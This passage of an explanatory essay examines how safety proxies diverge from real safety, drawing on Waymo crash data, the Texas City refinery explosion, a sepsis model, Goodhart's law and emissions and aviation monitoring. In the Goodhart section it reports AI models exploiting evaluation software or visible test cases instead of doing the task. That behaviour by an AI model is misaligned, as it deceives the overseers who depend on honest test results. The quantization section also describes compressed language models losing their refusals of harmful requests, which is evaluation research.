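Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

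| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance cannot explain the difference for these three outcomes, but the size of the reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, and 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

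### How the benchmark changes the result

Waymo limits the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Dividing crashes by all vehicles' miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe in the comparison, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

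Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million Waymo miles to the end of 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

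The result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo had reported 372 driverless crashes that met the study's other conditions. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles and make the cars look 83 percent worse than human drivers, while including only the 25 that the researchers were confident about would make the cars look 88 percent better.

Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because many crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But their percentages imply that police were involved in about 92 of the 577 crashes they excluded across all companies. If police involvement had been the test, about 180 crashes would have qualified instead of 159. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives a rate about 60 percent below the human one. This estimate is rough, since police may attend a minor crash just because it involves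 a robotaxi. Still, it suggests that the conclusion does not depend on how the researchers read the narratives.

The local results are less consistent. The IIHS study found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a rate 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer data show nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark, so the earlier result probably reflects the small sample.

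### Disputes over reporting and comparability

Companies write the crash reports themselves, and nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and that the regulator can investigate inconsistencies. This is a good reason to trust the counts of severe crashes more than those of minor ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the narratives alone can mislead. A language model applied a written test of whether each crash was worth reporting to the police, and it judged that 7.5 percent of the injury crashes were not, because their narratives omitted the injury recorded elsewhere in the report.

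That study also works around the lack of mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates, so it can include every company. Among driverless crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In rear-end crashes, another vehicle struck the automated vehicle about eight times as often as the automated vehicle struck the one in front, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. These ratios show how the cars crash but not how often, since a company could have the same mix and twice as many crashes of every type.

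Empty cars also complicate the comparison because they have fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody inside the vehicle in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 44 percent when the automated vehicle was occupied and 66 percent for human drivers. Waymo points out that airbag crashes, which don't depend on occupancy, fell by as much as injury crashes. The reply is persuasive. Even if Waymo's injury rate were multiplied by 44/28 to adjust for empty cars, it would be about 1.05 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark.

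Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that no public mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers. It cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison accounts for the age of the vehicles but doesn't exclude drunk or distracted drivers.

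None of the benchmarks fully adjusts for the time of day or the type of street. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48 percent of Waymo's crashes and 8 percent of human drivers'. Driving at night probably raises Waymo's crash rate relative to the benchmarks, while driving on slower streets probably lowers it, especially for severe crashes.

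Waymo also pools miles from all its software versions, and argues that recent miles dominate the total. They do, since 79 percent of the miles came after the 56.7-million-mile study, but the total is a poor way to detect a bad update. At the average rate, a version that drove 5 million miles would have about 3.4 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, a check at 95 percent confidence would miss the change nearly two times in three.

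The results also apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports that Cruise, a former competitor, had a higher driverless crash rate than Waymo in San Francisco.

### What the data say about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. We can roughly estimate how close it is to having enough from the IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect 6.0 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, or 3.0 if the rate on the slower streets that Waymo uses were half as high.

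| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Chance of this many or fewer, if 6.0 expected | Chance of this many or fewer, if 3.0 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 43% |
| 3 | 15% | 65% |

Waymo's count of three crashes with serious injury or death means that at most three confirmed crashes were fatal, but the count excludes cases for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Against the higher benchmark, zero or one fatal crash would confirm that the cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, while two or three would leave the claim undecided. Against the lower benchmark, even zero would fall just short of confirming it. The claim about deaths therefore depends on the number of fatal crashes, which Waymo has not published, and on which benchmark is used, which is still unsettled.

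### Predictions and outcomes

Outperforming human drivers also doesn't show that Waymo's predictions were accurate. Checking those predictions requires the predicted collision rates that Waymo uses in its release decisions. Favarò and colleagues say that observations after deployment should eventually confirm such estimates, but neither their paper nor Waymo's safety data hub includes the predicted rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with the observed ones.

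*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is the closest thing to a published prediction. It describes every actual collision in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, along with simulated collisions showing what might otherwise have happened. Among all these collisions, actual and simulated, Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in simulation. This is consistent with the later IIHS finding that Waymo's cars did this 91 percent less often than human drivers. However, the paper describes the system at one point in time and does not forecast a crash rate for later versions or other cities.

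Outsiders couldn't make this comparison for other companies even if those companies published their predictions. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Without a company's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its observed rate.

The missing predictions matter because a good crash record does not show that the proxies behind a release were accurate. Suppose Waymo had predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, or about 136 over 271.3 million miles. The actual total was 183, so the prediction would clearly have been too low, even though the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

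## How a proxy comes apart from the property

A proxy has diverged from the property it stands for when the proxy still passes but the property does not hold, or when the two move in different directions. A developer who watches only the proxy will not notice the divergence, and the right correction depends on its cause.

### The link changes with conditions

The pass mark for the braking car assumes that one late response in ten causes a serious injury. Suppose the operator moves the fleet to faster roads, where three in ten do. A car that responds late in one conflict per 1,000 still passes, but it now causes three serious injuries per 100 million miles, three times the tolerable rate. To restore the tolerable rate, the developer would have to tighten the pass mark to one late response per 3,000 conflicts, and a zero-failure test would take about 9,000 conflicts instead of 3,000.

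Real roads differ by at least this much. Koopman and Widen (2024) cite Pennsylvania crash data in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. In those data, state highways outside the Interstate system, the most dangerous type of road, have about five times as many deaths per mile as the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the safest. A fleet that only used the Turnpike could match the state's average death rate and still be much more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

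Conditions can also change for a whole fleet at once. Koopman and Widen cite an overloaded mobile network and a power cut that disables traffic signals. Human drivers would respond differently from one another, but cars running the same software could all make the same mistake at the same time. Most of the statistics used to judge a safety claim assume that failures are independent, so a good record before such an event is little evidence of how the fleet will perform during it.

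A rise in injuries per late response can show a developer that the link between the two has changed, but it takes a long time to appear. The safety performance indicator for this ratio fails at four serious injuries in ten late responses. If the risk of injury tripled, the indicator would still miss the change about two times in three. Sorting late responses by speed, lighting and type of road reveals a shift sooner and lets the developer set a separate pass mark for each group. This requires more testing, because each group needs enough conflicts for its own pass/fail result.

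### The proxy leaves out part of the property

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of such accidents acceptably (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

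The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar problems, which can kill many people at once. Better handrails reduce falls but do not stop a tower from overflowing, so injury rates can improve while the risk of an explosion grows.

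The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that personal injury measures were the only safety measures in BP's incentive schemes, managers' contracts and plant goals. Managers increased the site's bonuses even after three people died there in 2004. The process data contained clear warnings. Over five years, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not check the computer records for them. On the day of the explosion, the control system at one point showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet.

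According to EHS Today, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's injury record when the explosion happened. Managers were also praising the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig for a low injury rate on the day the rig exploded in 2010.

The argument about injury rates continued after Texas City. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* quotes a defender of the refining industry who pointed out that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing overall. Bill Hoyle, a former CSB investigations manager, replied that Texas City had also had a very low injury rate while its process safety was in shambles. His example shows why the injury rate could not establish whether refineries were safe in 2008, though it does not show that they were unsafe.

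The obvious remedy is to measure what the proxy misses. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes an industry standard, first released in 2010, that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for national public reporting, and the others are for use within each plant. But these indicators work only if people report what happens. Shortly before the explosion, Texas City's business plan noted that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences. In such a plant, reported near-misses could fall because the plant is safer or because workers are more afraid to report them.

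Crash rates also leave out some of the harm robotaxis can cause. A car that stops in its lane when unsure what to do is less likely to hit something, but it may block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen note that San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of interference, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country.

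More cases followed in 2026. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that one of the company's cars had blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). An official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said the problem was resolved quickly and did not significantly affect patient care. In Dallas, a Waymo car held up emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. A remote worker reportedly added to the delay by asking a police officer for identification. Another entry, OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026), reports that the US road-safety regulator has demanded urgent fixes.

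These reports do not show that anyone died because of a delay. Finding out would require linking each blockage to the patient's outcome, and a robotaxi company has no access to patient records. But it can measure how often and for how long its cars block emergency vehicles. Developers usually learn about omissions like this one from the people affected, so they need to ask fire departments as well as their own engineers what could go wrong.

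### The population differs from the test set

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

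Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

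That last figure depends heavily on how common sepsis is in the population. The model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis and 17 percent of those without it. At the same rates, on a ward where 20 percent of patients had sepsis, about 33 percent of its alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the share of correct alerts will match what was measured elsewhere, even if the model flags patients with and without sepsis at the same rates in both places.

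The poor result came partly from the different patients and partly from Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, which differed from Epic's. The timing of predictions also matters, because even an accurate warning is of little use once the doctor has noticed the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did little better than chance, if at all, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy probably came from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests they had ordered.

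These results describe the original model. In 2022 Epic released a revised version, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training reduces the mismatch, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model that needs its own validation. A small hospital may have few sepsis cases to validate it on.

A hospital can look for this kind of divergence by running the model without showing anyone the alerts and comparing its predictions with later diagnoses. An alert rate far from the one the developer reported is an early warning, since it appears before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. Similarly, the braking car's developer could run the new software while a human drives in a new city. The software's decisions would not affect the traffic, though, so the developer would have to estimate what would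 have happened if the software had been driving.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also fail because people use it as a target. The usual statement of Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, gives this statement and lists four variants identified by Manheim and Garrabrant. The examples below apply these variants to the braking car.

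| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score partly selects for luck | The developer releases the version with the fewest late responses, some of which it avoided by chance |
| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones | Braking earlier prevents injuries until the car brakes for everyone on the pavement and other cars run into it |
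| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the property | The developer caps braking force to reduce hard braking, but the situations that called for it remain |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the proxy for another goal | A supplier tunes its detector to recognise the dummies on the test track |

The regressional variant needs no mistake or bad faith. Suppose a developer compares several software versions that average one late response per 1,000 conflicts. If the true rates and the measurement errors both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a version's true rate is:

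expected true rate = average + k × (measured rate − average)

Here k is the share of the variation between measured rates that reflects real differences between versions. If k is 0.5 and the best version has a measured rate of 0.4 per 1,000, its expected true rate is 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.7. Half of the apparent improvement was luck and will probably disappear when the developer tests that version again.

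Ulurmak and Kurban warn that one cannot identify the variant from a symptom alone. A good test score followed by a poor field record is compatible with any of the four variants. Retesting on fresh conflicts can help distinguish them. If the score gets worse, luck or overfitting to the old conflicts is a likely explanation for the original good score. If it stays good while injuries remain high, the problem is more likely the link between late responses and injuries, or the fresh tests may be as easy to exploit as the old ones.

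Most tuning is honest, but it can still make test results look better than performance on the road. Suppose a car responds late in five of 1,000 recorded conflicts. Engineers fix those five cases, and a replay of the same recordings then shows no late responses. If some of the fixes work only in those exact situations, the rate on new conflicts might be three per 1,000. The car has improved, but much less than the replay suggests. The engineers have done nothing wrong unless they present the replay as evidence of the rate on the road.

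Deliberate gaming means improving the measure while knowing that the property has not improved, or while hiding that it has got worse. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that detected when they were undergoing an emissions test. One way to distinguish gaming from real improvement is to ask whether the developer would still want the change if nobody measured the proxy. The developer would still want a fix that helps the car detect pedestrians in the rain, but not software that makes the car behave differently on the test track.

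A developer that trains a system to achieve high scores can end up with one that games the test, even if the developer wants it to do the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describing cases in which models exploited the evaluation software or the visible test cases instead of completing the task. These cases show that such gaming happens, but not how often.

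Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo engineers track frequently measured "hillclimbing" metrics to see whether each software change improves performance. These metrics inform release reviews but are not among the twelve formal criteria, and Waymo says it does not use them as the cost function of a formal optimisation. This separation makes the metrics less likely to diverge from actual performance, but they can still do so, because engineers who repeatedly keep the changes that score well are selecting for the metrics, including their errors.

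The clearest sign that a proxy is diverging from the property it stands for is a growing gap between results on the measure engineers use and results on a similar one they have not seen. The reason to hold some tests back from engineers is to detect this gap.

### The system changes but the proxy stays the same

A proxy that worked for one version of a system may not work for the next. Kadadekar (2026) studied this in language models in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Developers often check that a quantized model still writes good answers, and may assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

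Kadadekar tested that assumption on six open models from four families, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including the six baselines. The formats were a seven-level range called GGUF and two four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. The study ran the same tests on each combination, covering quality, refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The quality tests included comparing the meaning and wording of answers with reference answers.

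The study classed a compressed model as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine compressed models met this definition, and a tenth missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Compression format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
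|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K (GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who tested safety only if quality had dropped could have approved all of these. But none of the 22 combinations in the four least compressed GGUF formats below the baseline was a hidden danger.

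Each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures also had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Unrelated measures would usually show the same pattern. If the sign in each of six models were a coin toss, both signs would appear 97 percent of the time. The result still counts against using quality as a proxy, but the large losses of refusal are much stronger evidence.

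The size of those losses depends partly on how refusals are identified. Kadadekar used both text patterns and an AI judge, which sometimes disagreed widely. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 responses, agreed with the first on 89.9 percent, and did not change the classification of any of the ten cases. But one of the nine hidden dangers, with a listed loss of 13.6 points, used a format in which the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 8.2 points. It would not meet the 10-point threshold on the judge's figures alone. The losses of more than 50 points do not depend on how refusals are identified. The study used no human graders, and its results may not apply to much larger models.

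Kadadekar recommends testing quality and safety in parallel after compression, and also proposes a screen that takes less work than full safety testing. It uses four features of how a model phrases its refusals, such as how varied their opening words are. Compressed models that refused less often than before also tended to lose their standard opening phrases. The screen sent all ten dangerous cases for full safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 compressed models as low-risk. Because Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same 45 models, the screen could do worse on others. Even for models like these, detecting ten cases out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent.

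The warning sign here is a change to the system, which the developer knows about before any proxy's value changes. After each update, the developer should therefore check which safety evidence relied on the changed part. Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but for the braking car that would mean another 3,000 conflicts each time.

### Net risk or several constraints

Most claims about automated driving compare total harm with that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should cause less harm overall, but argue that it should also meet several other constraints at the same time:

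- It should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians or children.
- It should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligence in a person, and it should be good at avoiding other people's mistakes.
- It should conform to the industry's own safety standards.
- None of its individual behaviours should pose an unreasonable risk.
- Its makers should be transparent and accountable, and should not use test drivers or customers as scapegoats for immature technology.

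Their main argument is that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians have not agreed to the exchange and may not benefit from it.

A total can also hide what caused an improvement. Suppose the average human-driven car has 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic emergency braking would reduce this to 70. A company's cars with both emergency braking and automated driving have 90 crashes over the same distance. The company can truthfully report 10 percent fewer crashes than average, but its cars have 29 percent more crashes than they would with emergency braking alone. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11 percent more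 crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. Those users still did much better than the average US vehicle.

Courts and regulators also judge particular acts. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot cite 40 years of safe driving as proof of innocence, and US regulators usually order recalls over a specific dangerous behaviour, not a poor overall crash rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) accepts the company's case that its cars are significantly safer than human drivers, but reports that they have kept failing to stop for school buses. If no child has been hit, these failures do not show up in the injury rate.

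Koopman and Widen also object that net risk takes too long to measure. This argument is weaker now than when they wrote. Robotaxi companies then claimed one to three million miles each, but Waymo's driverless cars have now covered more than 270 million, enough to show a large reduction in injuries, though not yet in deaths.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call the choice between the two approaches "false". They say a developer needs both aggregate measures, such as injuries per million miles, and measures of behaviour in single events, such as whether the car obeyed a traffic rule. They also object to framing the debate as a conflict between maximising benefits and following moral principles. Waymo's release criteria cover some of what crash rates omit, including how much its cars delay other vehicles.

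This is a good answer to the criticism that Waymo looks only at totals, but it does not settle what to do when measures conflict. Under Koopman and Widen's approach, a car that fails one constraint is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Waymo weighs its twelve criteria together and says that a single failing indicator rarely establishes an unreasonable risk. The choice of measure within each criterion also matters, because a three-minute delay adds almost nothing to a fleet's average, whether it holds up a commuter or a fire engine. Waymo would need to count delays to emergency vehicles separately to detect the difference, and its published criteria do not specify whether it does.

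Strict constraints also have drawbacks. If a safe car has a 95 percent chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 74 percent chance of passing all six. A complete ban on shifting risk would rule out Goodall's hypothetical car, which would save 900 lives. Risk is also harder to measure for smaller groups. Waymo, for example, has had few crashes with cyclists.

The case for constraints is strongest where a developer can fix the problem at a reasonable cost, as when a vehicle fails to stop for school buses. A good overall record doesn't justify leaving such a problem unfixed. The case is weaker where protecting one group would put more people in another group at risk. Somebody has to make that trade-off, and a net figure at least shows its size.

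### What the remedies cost

Using several proxies helps only if they fail for different reasons. Kadadekar used three measures of quality, and none had a consistent relationship with refusal across the six models. At Texas City, extra counts of near-misses would have come from the same frightened workers as the existing reports. An automatic record of liquid levels would have been more independent, provided the gauge could measure a full tower and somebody read the results. Each additional proxy also costs money to collect and adds false alarms. If alarms become routine, people may start to ignore them.

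Held-back tests are the best protection against tuning, whether honest or not. The developer must collect good data and then not learn from it, and once engineers have studied and fixed the failures in one held-back test, they need new data for the next. A held-back test also misses whatever the developer's data collection missed. Held-back recordings from one city do not show how the system will behave in another, and held-back tests of quality do not show whether it will refuse a harmful request. Letting an outside body choose and run the tests reduces this problem, as the independent study of Epic's model did, but outsiders need access to the system.

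Periodic checks against real outcomes can detect divergence whatever its cause, because they do not depend on the link between the proxy and the harm, but they are the slowest remedy. Suppose again that the share of late responses causing serious injury has risen from one in ten to three in ten. The developer needs about 25 late responses to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A fleet performing at the pass mark would have to drive 250 million miles to produce that many. By then, it would have seriously injured seven or eight people on average, instead of the two or three that the acceptance criterion allows.

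Such checks also miss harms that nobody records or links to the system, such as a death after a robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

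## How three regulatory regimes check proxies in service

Aviation and emissions regulators have long checked proxies after approval, and in 2026 the United Nations adopted rules that require similar checks for automated driving. This section compares the three regimes by the property the regulator cares about, the proxy and pass mark that stand in for it, who takes measurements in service, and what happens after a failure.

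### Aircraft height-keeping

Until the late 1990s, airliners cruising above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which makes them less accurate where the air is thin. Better instruments let regulators reduce the gap to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, first over the North Atlantic in 1997, then in Europe in 2002 and the US in 2005. The change added six cruising levels and halved the margin for error.

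The property is the rate of fatal accidents caused by aircraft colliding with traffic on the next level. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, allows 2.5 per billion flight hours from technical height errors, and counts a collision as two accidents because it involves two aircraft. The limit is therefore 1.25 collisions per billion flight hours, and testing it directly under the zero-failure rule would take 2.4 billion flight hours without a collision. ICAO instead uses a collision-risk model, which in outline is:

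accidents per flight hour = passings per flight hour × P(sideways overlap) × P(vertical overlap)

A passing occurs when an aircraft meets an oncoming one on the next level of the same route. ICAO's reference values are 2.5 passings per flight hour and a 0.058 chance that the two aircraft are close enough sideways to touch. The permitted chance that they have also lost their whole vertical separation is then:

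2.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (2.5 × 0.058) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

The braking car's limit on late responses came from the same kind of calculation. But aircraft lose 1,000 feet of separation far too rarely for anyone to measure a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so ICAO also limits the height errors of individual aircraft.

| Height error, in either direction | Largest permitted proportion |
|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2 in 1,000 |
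| More than 500 feet | 3.5 in 1 million |
| More than 650 feet | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1.7 in 100 million |

About 1,500 independent measurements with no error above 300 feet would be enough to confirm the first limit at 95 percent confidence. Confirming the last limit would take about 176 million, so analysts have to fit a curve to the smaller errors and extend it to the larger ones, which carries the same risks as extrapolating from near-crashes to crashes.

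Air traffic control can see part of the height error, because an aircraft's transponder reports when it drifts from its assigned level. The other part, altimetry system error, doesn't show up in the cockpit or on the controller's screen, because the pilot's display, the autopilot and the transponder all rely on the same pressure measurement. An aircraft flying 300 feet too low can therefore report that it is at its assigned level, and its collision-avoidance system uses the same wrong height. Similarly, a car that never detects a pedestrian cannot report that it missed one.

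Regional monitoring agencies measure an aircraft's height without using its altimeter. Ground stations calculate the aircraft's position, including its height, from the times at which its transponder signal reaches several receivers. The agencies then use weather data to work out the true height of the assigned pressure level and compare it with the measured height. They also use the satellite-derived height that many aircraft now broadcast, which lets them check far more flights with ordinary receivers. Although this height comes from the aircraft itself, the satellite receiver does not share the altimeter's faults.

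For a group of similar aircraft, the average altimetry error must not exceed 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations must not exceed 245 feet. If one aircraft's error exceeds 245 feet, its operator must investigate and correct the error, and the national authority can withdraw its permission to fly in this airspace.

Repeated measurements of the same aircraft showed that some altimetry errors drifted over time. One possible cause is wear or damage around the static ports, the small openings that sample outside air pressure. An error that starts at 100 feet and grows by 20 feet a year would pass an initial check but exceed 245 feet after just over seven years. Since 2010, ICAO has required operators to have at least two aircraft of each type group monitored every two years or every 1,000 flight hours per aircraft, whichever is longer.

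The other factors in the model can change too. The 0.058 chance of sideways overlap assumes that aircraft typically stray about 0.3 nautical miles to either side of their route. If satellite navigation reduces this to 0.05, the chance rises to about 0.34, and the collision risk becomes nearly six times as high with no change in height errors. Pilots on many oceanic routes can offset this by flying up to two nautical miles to the right of the centreline.

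Height measurements also cover only technical errors. ICAO's overall target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours includes accidents caused by mistakes, such as a pilot climbing to the wrong level or one control centre failing to tell the next about a change. The monitoring agencies depend on reports of these mistakes, which are the main reason their estimates of total risk have exceeded the target in several regions. This reliance on reports creates the same weakness seen at Texas City, because a region looks safer when people report fewer mistakes.

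### Vehicle emissions

For emissions, the property is the pollution cars produce in everyday use. For decades the proxy was the mass of pollutant per kilometre on a fixed laboratory cycle, in which a car on rollers follows a set pattern of speeds. The pass mark was a legal limit, such as 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for a diesel car under the EU's Euro 6 standard. A fixed cycle makes results comparable, but it also means that engineers know exactly what a test looks like and can write software to recognise it.

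In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary US roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road as well, so neither diesel technology nor the analysers seemed likely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

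Volkswagen offered a software fix, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that their emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test and turned down the emission controls at other times. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The researchers could find the discrepancy without access to the software or any suspicion of fraud, because they could measure the same pollutant in the same units under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

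The EU was already preparing on-road tests and made them a condition of approval from 2017. A conformity factor sets how far the on-road result may exceed the laboratory limit. For nitrogen oxides it started at 2.1, which allowed a diesel car to emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. Later rules reduced it to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams. The first factor gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars, while the last is meant to cover only the analysers' measurement error. The on-road test is still a proxy, because only trips within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style count.

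EU rules also require checks on cars already in use. Manufacturers, approval authorities and accredited independent laboratories can all carry out these checks. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. After a failure they can order a recall, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Fuel consumption is easier to monitor because the car can measure it continuously. New EU cars have had to record their lifetime fuel use since 2021. The first official report on these data, published in 2024, covered cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24 percent more fuel than in the laboratory test and diesel cars about 18 percent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official carbon dioxide figures. For plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, the campaign group Transport & Environment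 calculated a ratio of 4.9 from the EU's data.

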